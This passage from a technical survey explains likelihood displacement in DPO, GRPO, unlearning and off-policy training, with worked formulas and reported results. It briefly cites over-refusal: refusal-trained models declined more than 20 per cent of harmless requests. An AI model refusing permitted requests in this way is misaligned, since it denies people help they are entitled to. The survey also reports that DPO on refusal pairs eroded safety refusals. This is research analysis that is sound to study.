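Each coefficient α is the inner product of two prediction errors, where a prediction error is the vector e − p for the actual token at that position, and lies between −2 and 2. If α⁻ is positive, similar hidden states in the preferred and rejected responses push the preferred response down. If α⁺ is positive, similarity among the preferred response's own hidden states pushes it up. (The term m also changes slightly for long responses but stays non-negative.)

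This makes K, the carry-over factor in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, concrete. In this theory, K between two contexts is the inner product of their hidden states times the identity matrix. Changing a token's logit in one context therefore changes the same token's logit in the other, in proportion to that inner product.

The theory derives these formulas by treating every hidden state as a free parameter that training can change directly, an assumption called the unconstrained features model. In a real network, the hidden states all come from the same weights, so a training step that changes one also changes the others. The theory leaves out this effect and the network's architecture, and it describes the direction of change only at one moment, not over a whole training run. The experiments therefore have to show whether the formulas predict anything useful.

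### The CHES score

Across three models and two datasets, Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive. They therefore set them all to one, which turns the two double sums into something that a single pass over the data can compute. Let H₊ be the sum of the preferred response's hidden states and H₋ the sum of the rejected response's. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, of the pair is

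CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. A length-normalized version divides the inner product by the product of the two responses' lengths in tokens, and ‖H₊‖² by the square of the preferred response's length.

Suppose a preferred response has two tokens, with hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5. The table shows scores for three invented rejected responses, each paired with this preferred response. Their first hidden state is also (1, 0), because both responses in a pair follow the same prompt.

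| Rejected response's hidden states | Sum | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0.08 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 − 5 = −2 | −0.50 |

The first rejected response has the same hidden states as the preferred one and scores 0, which isn't the maximum. The second scores higher because it has an extra token that resembles the others. CHES also isn't symmetric. If the three-token response were preferred and the two-token response rejected, the score would be 8 − 13 = −5.

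To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences. They took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO. In OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the higher a subset's score, the more displacement it caused. The preferred responses in the highest-scoring subsets became much less likely, while those in the lowest-scoring subsets became more likely.

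They then ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to small edit distances, but neither ranking predicted it. At almost every percentile of both measures, the preferred responses became more likely on average, so displacement is far from universal even in small models.

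Part of CHES's success could be due to length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden states on UltraFeedback were positive, so each extra rejected token usually raises the score. One of the ten highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B, about braiding hair, had a preferred answer of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B, about a recipe for crab bisque, had a preferred answer of 508 tokens and a rejected one of 16. When the rejected response is longer, DPO also lowers the probability of more tokens. Neither of the two alternatives in the test is the plain difference in length, and comparing CHES with that difference would show how much the hidden states add.

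### Interference between pairs

Training on one pair can also lower the probability of another pair's preferred response. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that the effect of a second pair on the first depends on the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient. This coefficient is negative if the second pair rejects the token that the first prefers. It is also negative if the second pair involves two other tokens and the second pair's preferred token is more likely than its rejected one given the first prompt.

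Suppose "Yes" is the preferred response in the first pair, and the second pair trains the model to answer a different prompt with "Sure" instead of "Certainly". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30 and "Certainly" 0.05 on the first prompt, the coefficient is 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. The inner products between prompts were positive for all the Persona prompts checked, so training on the second pair would lower the probability of "Yes" on the first prompt, although the two pairs don't contradict each other. It would also raise the probability of "Sure" on that prompt, which is probably harmless in this case.

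*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts more emphasis on interference between pairs. After one step on a single pair, the preferred response and others with a similar meaning became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed. When training covered many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in others, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. In the Persona experiments, training on a single pair was enough to cause it. The two findings are compatible because training on a pair can make its own preferred response more or less likely, depending on the gradients of its two responses.

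Carry-over between prompts also happens outside DPO. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, and the models also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. They trained the models on about 370 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and when both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

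The models refused so often that over 70 per cent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. In one pair, the preferred response was "I cannot write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme" and the rejected response was "I can't help you with a pyramid scheme". Both continued with the same offer of other help.

After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. When asked again for the pyramid scheme email, Llama wrote one. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

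Training only on pairs in which both responses were refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs in which neither was. The result for non-refusals is less surprising, since training on those pairs directly raises the probability of a harmful answer. The result for refusals fits the account of "No" and "Never", because lowering the probability of one refusal also weakens features that other refusals share.

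The high learning rate probably made the effect stronger. For each model and dataset, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest one that still lowered the loss by the end of training. For these pairs, it was 50 times the rate used in the Persona experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage, but the loss would have fallen in either case, so it could not have been used to detect the problem.

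### Comparing the remedies

They tried three ways to prevent the drop in refusals. The first kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES. The second kept all the pairs but added a supervised term to the loss to raise the probability of the preferred response. In the notation from the start of this section, a term with coefficient λ adds λ · ‖g₊‖², which is never negative, to the growth rate of that response's log-probability. The third replaced the pairs with ones from SORRY-Bench, in which people had labelled one response from another model as a refusal and a second as a non-refusal.

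All three prevented the drop, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. The table shows how the average log-probability of the preferred responses changed.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

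After filtering, the models refused more often, even though the preferred responses still became much less likely. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals, which makes this displacement benign. With the supervised term, the preferred responses became more likely, but refusals increased less. The log-probability of the preferred responses is therefore a poor guide to whether training has made a model safer, and counting refusals in fresh samples is more informative.

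Filtering worked with only 5 per cent of the training set, or about 18 pairs. With the paper's settings of one epoch and batches of 32, that is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Less training could explain part of the smaller damage, but not a rise in refusals. The benefit lasted when up to 15 per cent of the pairs were kept and disappeared beyond that.

The length-normalised score mostly picked out pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. The judge's labels already identify these pairs, so an obvious comparison would be to train on all of them, whatever their score. Training on the human-labelled pairs comes closest to this, but other models wrote those responses, and Razin and colleagues used a learning rate five times lower.

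A more recent result is consistent with the advice to use clearly different responses. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models in Hausa with DPO on pairs that preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt and wrongly refused only 11 per cent of harmless ones. But 94 to 95 per cent of the refusals were of low quality, whereas 32 to 45 per cent were of high or medium quality after supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO may have shifted probability from fluent refusals to clumsy ones, which would be a milder form of displacement, but the drop in quality could have other causes.

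Filtering has a drawback when the goal is general helpfulness instead of refusal. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Training on 90 per cent of the pairs gave scores of 8.13 and 13.91 on two measures of alignment, while training on only half gave 6.16 and 11.93. Pairs that cause displacement can evidently still teach the model something, and the paper proposes changing how models train on difficult pairs instead of discarding them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes similar pairs as a likely cause of displacement and CHES filtering as a remedy, but it bases this on the earlier experiments.

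### How often is displacement harmless?

Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be benign in much of the work on general instruction following, because DPO has improved many models at it, and they don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. An open-ended question about the weather or a recipe has thousands of acceptable answers, so it matters little if one loses probability to another. Their theory can't settle how often displacement is benign, because for long responses the coefficients that determine which other responses gain probability can be positive or negative.

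Accuracy on preference pairs, a usual measure of preference training, doesn't establish that a model writes better answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model can rank the preferred response correctly while both responses lose probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that when the two responses together lose probability, it goes to responses outside the training distribution. Any probability the pair loses must go to other responses, which can be good or bad, because those responses can include better answers that nobody put in the dataset.

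*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that displacement can be part of what a model should learn. If people's preferences combine many criteria, the preference data may favour a wide range of responses, and the best policy then spreads its probability more widely than the reference model does. Preferred responses that were among the most probable under the reference model would therefore lose probability. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about complex tasks such as following general instructions.

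The evidence on flattening is mixed and inconclusive. In the DPO-Shift experiments, Yang and colleagues found that after DPO far fewer test responses fell in the range of log-probabilities that had been most common before, and more fell in some other ranges. This is compatible with flattening, but their histograms cover only the responses in the dataset. Ren and Sutherland found that the most likely tokens in their models became more likely during DPO, which is evidence against flattening. However, they measured next-token predictions within given responses, while the flattening hypothesis is about the distribution over whole responses.

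Displacement should be harmless less often when few answers are acceptable. Most mathematics problems have one correct result and a limited number of ways to reach it, so almost any response that gains probability from a correct solution will be wrong. Razin and colleagues suggest this is one reason several earlier studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

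## Is it safer to lower a model's own fresh samples than old or borrowed ones?

DPO usually trains on pairs that people or other models wrote some time ago, whereas GRPO lowers responses that the current model has just produced. Fresh samples should be safer because they tend to be likely responses, and lowering a likely response spreads its probability over the others instead of concentrating it on the most likely one. A response that has become rare is also rarely sampled again, so training stops pushing it down. These advantages hold on average, and a single update on a few samples can still go wrong.

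### The same wrong answers in different proportions

Suppose that, of the five responses with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03, only the third is correct. Every training update lowers the probability of a wrong answer. Fresh samples contain the wrong answers in proportion to their current probabilities, while a fixed dataset can contain them in any proportion, such as equal numbers of each. The table gives the average first-order change in probability per wrong sample and per unit of step size.

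| Response | Probability | Share of fresh wrong samples | Change with fresh samples | Share of fixed set | Change with fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.019 | 0.25 | +0.096 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.003 | 0.25 | −0.048 |
| Third (correct) | 0.10 | none | +0.014 | none | −0.009 |
| Fourth | 0.07 | 0.08 | +0.002 | 0.25 | −0.026 |
| Fifth | 0.03 | 0.03 | +0.001 | 0.25 | −0.012 |

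Lowering the fresh samples raises the correct answer's probability the most and reduces that of the most likely wrong answer, whereas lowering the fixed set reduces the correct answer's probability and raises that of the most likely wrong answer a lot. Both sets contain the same four answers, but the most likely wrong answer makes up two thirds of the fresh samples and a quarter of the fixed set.

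The result for fresh samples doesn't depend on these numbers. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update on fresh samples, so lowering the wrong answers has the same average effect as raising the correct answer whenever the model produces it.

### Correct responses that barely gain

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO training sometimes raises the log-probability of a correct response by no more than a small constant, or even lowers it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs even though GRPO uses fresh or nearly fresh samples, so the correct ones should become more likely.

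They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems from MATH, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model wrote eight responses per problem, and they kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. For each of these problems, they reset the model to its original parameters, made a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. In a second version, they set all negative advantages to zero, so the update only raised the correct responses.

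With ordinary GRPO, the correct responses became less likely on a significant portion of the problems for the DeepSeek model, and their probability changed little on many problems for the other two. When the update didn't lower the wrong responses, the correct ones gained much more, often several times as much on the problems where GRPO had done worst. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was a partial exception, since on some problems its correct responses gained more when the update also lowered the wrong ones.

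The wrong responses on the worst-affected problems were often nearly right. Some had a mistake near the end, and others reached the correct answer but gave it in the wrong format. In one problem, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly but leaves 29 out of the final set, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO lowers the probability of the correct list of primes along with that of the mistake.

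This can hurt a correct response. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so that the advantages are +1 and −1, and that one correct response and three wrong ones begin with the same step. The net weight on that step is 1 − 3 = −2, so the update lowers its probability, and the correct response may lose more probability there than it gains later. Lowering it may be right, since the step led to a correct answer in only one case out of four, compared with three out of four for the other responses. But it is harmful if the step was sound and the three failures were bad luck.

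Responses rarely share whole passages word for word, but changing the probability of one also affects others with similar hidden states. Deng and colleagues extend the theory of *Unintentional Unalignment* from pairs of responses to groups. They score each problem by how much more lowering the wrong responses is expected to reduce the probability of the correct ones than raising the correct ones is expected to increase it. The ten highest-scoring problems included five of the ten on which correct responses gained least for the DeepSeek model (out of 57 problems) and six of the ten for the Qwen model (out of 47), compared with about two expected by chance for each model.

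### Why the average guarantee does not settle the matter

Let g₊ and g₋ now stand for the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong samples. With right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update is proportional to g₊ − g₋, because the advantages add up to zero. The average log-probability of the correct samples then changes in proportion to

‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩

This is the same expression as for a DPO pair, but fresh sampling adds a constraint. Averaged over everything the model might write, the gradient of the log-probability is zero. If the success rate is P, and G₊ and G₋ are the averages over all correct and all wrong responses, then

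P · G₊ + (1 − P) · G₋ = 0

G₋ therefore points in the opposite direction to G₊, so their inner product is never positive. Lowering the probability of the wrong responses would raise that of the correct ones in a very large group, but in a group of eight the sampled gradients can align by chance, and the correct responses then become less likely too.

Chance alignment should average out over many problems, however, so it doesn't fully explain why removing the downward pushes helped so widely. The optimiser may be part of the reason. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each update so that its first step is about the same size however large the gradient is. The downward pushes would then use up part of that fixed-size step. But this wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more with the downward pushes on some problems.

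### Softening the penalty on shared steps

Deng and colleagues' remedy scores each token in a wrong response by how strongly lowering its probability would lower the probability of the correct responses in the same group. They call this score the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). If a token's score exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies its negative advantage by a factor below 1. The threshold depends on how strongly raising the probability of one correct response raises that of the others. In the prime number example, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which also belong in a correct solution.

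In the single-update experiment, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the correct responses' gains on all the problems shown, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. Some of this advantage comes from the design, because the method chooses the tokens using the same correct responses that the experiment measures.

Full training runs are a harder test. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks.

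| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the average gives the same weight to small and large benchmarks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the gain comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 35 to 47.5 per cent, or five more problems out of 40. The model's accuracy fell on two much larger benchmarks, from 66.6 to 65.6 per cent on MATH500 and from 29.9 to 26.8 per cent on Olympiad.

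With all the downward pushes removed, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.84 per cent, 1.3 points less than with ordinary GRPO. A larger rise in the probability of sampled correct responses therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

### Collapse in search agents

In a later paper from the same group, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by querying a search engine over Wikipedia. With plain GRPO, training collapsed within 300 steps in all four.

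They describe three phases of training. At first, rewards rose but the correct responses hardly became more likely. Between about steps 60 and 120, the correct responses slowly lost probability while rewards kept rising. After that, their probability fell sharply, gradients exploded and rewards collapsed. In single-update tests on the 3-billion-parameter instruct model, correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions during this last phase.

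These agents begin by writing a search query, which can be good even if the final answer is wrong. By step 140, about 60 per cent of wrong responses began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response's query. GRPO still lowered the probability of those queries. The first action was initially more likely than the second, but its probability fell faster and dropped below the second's at around step 110. Search results also contain text unlike anything the model would write, which makes the words it writes next less likely. Tokens with lower probability receive larger updates, and this creates a feedback loop that Deng and colleagues call a death spiral.

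Entropy rose slowly at first and then steeply, until the models produced nonsense. This rise doesn't look like squeezing, but one would expect it from lowering likely tokens, because their probability spreads over the rest of the vocabulary. That spread helps only if the likely tokens were bad.

To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues penalise updates that make a response with non-negative advantage less likely. The penalty applies only when the total log-probability of an action has fallen, and only to the tokens that caused the fall. Training of the 3-billion-parameter instruct model collapsed at around step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a very weak one. A penalty 20 times as strong prevented the collapse. Average accuracy over seven question-answering tests rose from 33.6 to 44.1 per cent for this model and from 35.0 to 48.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter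 base model. The starting figures are for GRPO and come from the best checkpoint before collapse in an earlier study, so they don't understate what GRPO can do.

The penalty's success doesn't prove that falling likelihoods caused the collapse, because the penalty would restrain a drifting model whatever the cause. Other researchers have blamed a mismatch between the software that generates samples and the software that trains on them. If the two compute slightly different probabilities, even fresh samples are a little off-policy.

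### Lowering has no natural stop

The second advantage of fresh samples matters most in long training runs. A log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. With free logits, a step of size s changes the sampled response's own logit by s · (1 − p). This change shrinks toward zero as steps raise the response and its probability p approaches 1, but grows toward s as steps lower the response and p approaches zero.

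How often training applies the push depends on where the samples come from. If the model draws its own samples, it produces the response with probability p, so the average direct push is

s · p · (1 − p)

which vanishes as the response becomes rare. If the response makes up a fixed share q of a dataset, the average push is

s · q · (1 − p)

which approaches s · q and stays there. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.03 and also makes up 3 per cent of the dataset. The average push is then the same in both cases, 0.029 per unit of step. Once the answer's probability has fallen to 0.0001, the push from fresh samples is 0.0001, while the push from the dataset is still 0.03, or 300 times as large. This late push hardly changes the answer's own probability, which is already close to zero, but it keeps changing the parameters that other responses share.

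### Collapse under gradient ascent

Machine unlearning shows what happens when training only lowers the probability of a fixed set of texts. The goal is to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private or copyrighted text. A simple method, gradient ascent, increases the usual training loss on that data, which is the same as lowering each text's probability with a constant weight.

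Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model fine-tuned on biographies of 200 fictitious authors has to forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove 5 per cent of the authors, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, while the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it ended up writing gibberish. Because of the fine-tuning, the biographies were likely responses at the start. Starting with likely responses therefore does not prevent collapse if training keeps lowering the same ones after they have become rare.

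Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is DPO without the preferred response. If ρ is the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

The factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.67 when the text has become a thousand times less likely, and about 0.02 when the text has become 10²⁰ times less likely. In a text of 100 tokens, a fall of only about 37 per cent in each token's probability makes the whole text 10²⁰ times less likely.

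Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than with gradient ascent. The log-probability falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of in proportion to the number of steps. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to the lower bound on its loss. That bound applies only to the loss, so the probability of the text can still fall indefinitely, though more and more slowly.

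In the TOFU tests, NPO balanced forgetting and general ability better than earlier methods. Combined with ordinary training on the data to be kept, it achieved reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the authors, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

### Choosing a baseline for old samples

On fresh samples, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, but on old ones it does. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the plain REINFORCE update on samples from another policy μ, with no correction for the difference. With free logits, the average change in the logit of response y is

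Δz_y = η · [ μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − (V_μ − V) · π(y) ]

Here V is the baseline, V_μ is the average reward of the policy that produced the samples, and π is the current policy. The first term depends only on the data, so it never fades. The effect of the second depends on the baseline:

- If V is below V_μ, the second term holds back responses in proportion to their current probability, so several can survive.
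- If V equals V_μ, the second term disappears, and the logits keep moving apart at a constant rate. In general, one response ends up with all the probability.
- If V is above V_μ, the second term raises the logits of likely responses most, which is the squeezing effect again.

Suppose the data come from the original five-response distribution and the second and third responses are correct, so that V_μ is 0.30. With a baseline of 0, the formula for the final policy gives the second response a probability of 0.67 and the third 0.33. With a baseline of 0.20, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and with 0.30 they are 1 and 0. All three policies always answer this prompt correctly, but the last never gives the third response, which is also correct.

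Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a bandit with 100 arms and an average reward of about 0.54 under the sampling policy. They ran 40 rounds of 500 steps, using the policy trained in each round to generate the samples for the next. Baselines at or above 0.54 left the policy stuck on one inferior arm. Baselines just below 0.54 worked better, but the final reward was still lower than with baselines of 0.5 or less.

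They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, with eight samples per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. The samples came from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 steps. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus an adjustment. Training accuracy improved as the adjustment rose towards zero, but at zero or above, training and test accuracy both collapsed. All seven Llama runs with an adjustment of zero collapsed, while runs with −0.1 were stable. They suggest a value of about −0.1 but say larger experiments are needed.

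Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the average log-probability of all the old samples, right and wrong, to the training objective. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both therefore interpret this as training the model to imitate the policy that produced the samples. This keeps the model close to the data, which can also limit how much it learns. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a lower baseline averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 per cent for GRPO. It did worse than GRPO on three of them, AMC23 and two years of AIME, where the problems are hard.

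### Weights that fade as a response becomes rare

A lower baseline weakens every downward push, including those on wrong answers the model still often gives. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) instead weaken the push on each wrong response as it becomes less likely. They point out that a baseline stops the downward pushes entirely only if it is no higher than the lowest reward, and then the model learns nothing from its failures.

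Their method, TOPR, uses importance weights. The importance weight of a response is π/μ, its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. TOPR gives correct responses their full weight and multiplies the weight of wrong ones by π/μ, up to a maximum of 1. A wrong answer that has fallen from 0.03 to 0.0001 gets a factor of 0.0033. A response appears in the data with frequency μ, so the average downward push is proportional to

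μ · min(π/μ, 1) = min(π, μ)

Once a response has become less likely than when it was sampled, the weight makes it count exactly as often as the current model would produce it. The push to lower its probability therefore weakens as it becomes rarer, as happens with fresh samples. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the training objective is bounded if the weight can fall to zero, and unbounded if the weight has any positive minimum and some rewards are negative.

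TOPR leaves correct responses at full weight because multiplying by π/μ would slow learning where a good response has become unlikely. This matters when most samples are wrong, since lowering their probability can also lower that of the few correct ones. In those conditions, TOPR recovered, but a version that also applied π/μ to correct responses did not.

In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training questions, and each method then made one pass over this fixed set. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, then degraded it until most of its solutions were malformed. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training only on correct solutions was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than TOPR did, so the wrong solutions were useful when their weights could shrink.

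TOPR also worked best when correct samples carried between about 10 and 20 per cent of the total weight, ignoring signs, on both GSM8K and MATH. This share depends on the baseline and on how many samples are correct. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of c gives correct samples a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of −(1 + c). If half the samples are correct and c is 0.7, the weights are 0.3 and −1.7, so correct samples carry 15 per cent of the total.

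This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who want more weight on correct samples. When half the samples are correct, their adjustment of −0.1 gives correct samples a weight of 1.1 and wrong ones −0.9, so correct samples get 55 per cent of the total absolute weight. But they use no importance weights, so the push to lower a wrong sample doesn't weaken as the sample's probability falls. TOPR can emphasise wrong samples strongly because its push does weaken.

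Capping the importance weights at 1 made little difference in the standard set-up, where a separate limit on gradient length kept updates small. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and used data with 60 per cent wrong solutions, TOPR still improved the model. Ordinary, uncapped importance weights increased the share of bad solutions from 12 per cent before training to 31 per cent.

### What clipping stops

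Clipping in PPO and GRPO stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen below 1 − ε times its value at sampling, typically 80 per cent of that value. Deng, Ren and colleagues derive this one-sided limit for GRPO. When the advantage is negative, the gradient is zero only below this limit, although Le Roux and colleagues describe it as also zero when the ratio of current to sampling probability exceeds 1 + ε.

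PPO's clipping doesn't limit the downward push on a token whose probability other updates have raised since sampling. The push grows as the probability rises, because the gradient is multiplied by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. A token that has gone from 0.10 to 0.50 gets five times the usual push.

Clipping also doesn't restore a token's probability if one large step takes it far below the limit, and it doesn't stop updates to other tokens from lowering it further through shared parameters. The limit resets with each new batch of samples, so a token whose probability falls by 20 per cent in each of ten batches ends up at about 11 per cent of its original probability. If the samples are fresh, the token appears less often as its probability falls, which slows the fall. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so it can't prevent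 lazy likelihood displacement in Deng, Ren and colleagues' single-update experiment.

When the dataset and μ are both fixed, clipping prevents training from lowering the sampled tokens' probabilities indefinitely, because the limit never moves. But samples that pass the limit stop contributing to training. In the GSM8K experiment, most samples soon left the permitted range, and PPO made little further progress.

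According to *ASymPO* (2026), clipping and a fixed reference also keep the upward and downward parts of the loss comparable in size. The paper deals with training systems that don't record how likely each sample was when the model produced it, and so can't use clipping or importance weights. The log-probabilities of right and wrong samples can then drift to different scales, so advantages that add up to zero no longer give a balanced loss.

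## Does penalising wrong answers narrow or widen what the model produces?

Penalising a wrong answer that the model strongly favours spreads probability over the alternatives, but penalising one that it rarely gives tends to concentrate probability on its favourite. Both happen during training, and researchers disagree about which matters more. One group found that models trained only on their mistakes kept more variety than models trained in the usual ways. Others attribute much of the loss of variety during reinforcement learning to the penalties.

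Both sides rely heavily on pass@k, which is an indirect measure of variety. On a single problem it depends only on the success rate, so it doesn't change if one correct solution loses probability to another. If pass@k falls over a whole benchmark while pass@1 rises, the model must have become worse at some of the problems. For example, a model that solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time has an average pass@1 of 26 per cent and an average pass@256 of nearly 100 per cent. If training changes the two success rates to 90 and 0.1 per cent, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 61 per cent.

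### Training on mistakes alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of reinforcement learning separately. Some runs only raised the probability of the model's correct answers, and others only lowered the probability of its wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight fresh answers per problem, and tested it with 256 samples per problem. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in per cent.

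| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| Both, correct answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

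Penalising wrong answers without rewarding correct ones raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, and kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level. The paper describes this as an improvement at every k, which is slightly too strong, because the trained model only ties with the base model on MATH at k = 128 and 256 and on AMC23 at k = 256. Rewarding correct answers alone fell behind the base model on MATH from k = 4 onwards. The differences on AIME are small in absolute terms, since the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent is two problems out of 30.

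The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length, which Zhu and colleagues switched off. They tested the model only up to k = 64. After training on wrong answers, it scored 94.0 per cent at k = 1 and 98.0 per cent at k = 64 on MATH, about the same as with GRPO or in thinking mode. Training on correct answers did not improve the model and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

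Entropy on the test problems followed the same order for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It stayed close to the base model's level with wrong answers only, dropped quickly with correct answers only, and fell more gradually with GRPO and PPO. All the runs included a small bonus for entropy, so penalties alone did not produce this stability. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers only, but not when training also included correct answers at a tenth of the weight.

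### Two methods with the same average update

As the previous section explained, lowering the probability of wrong responses has the same average effect on fresh samples as raising the probability of correct ones. The weighted mixture in the last row of the table just multiplies this average update by 1.1. Reusing each batch for several updates, clipping and averaging over tokens all make the two effects unequal, but the average update doesn't obviously explain why training only on wrong responses preserves entropy while training only on correct ones destroys it.

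Training on mistakes and training on correct answers respond differently to individual samples. Suppose a model produces two correct answers to a problem, each with a probability of 0.50, and never produces a wrong one. Training on mistakes then changes nothing. Training on correct answers raises the probability of whichever answer the model samples, and a step of size 1 takes it from 0.50 to 0.73. The other answer was equally likely to be sampled, so the average change is zero, but the model is now more likely to repeat the answer it sampled. Repeated updates tend to leave it with only one of the two.

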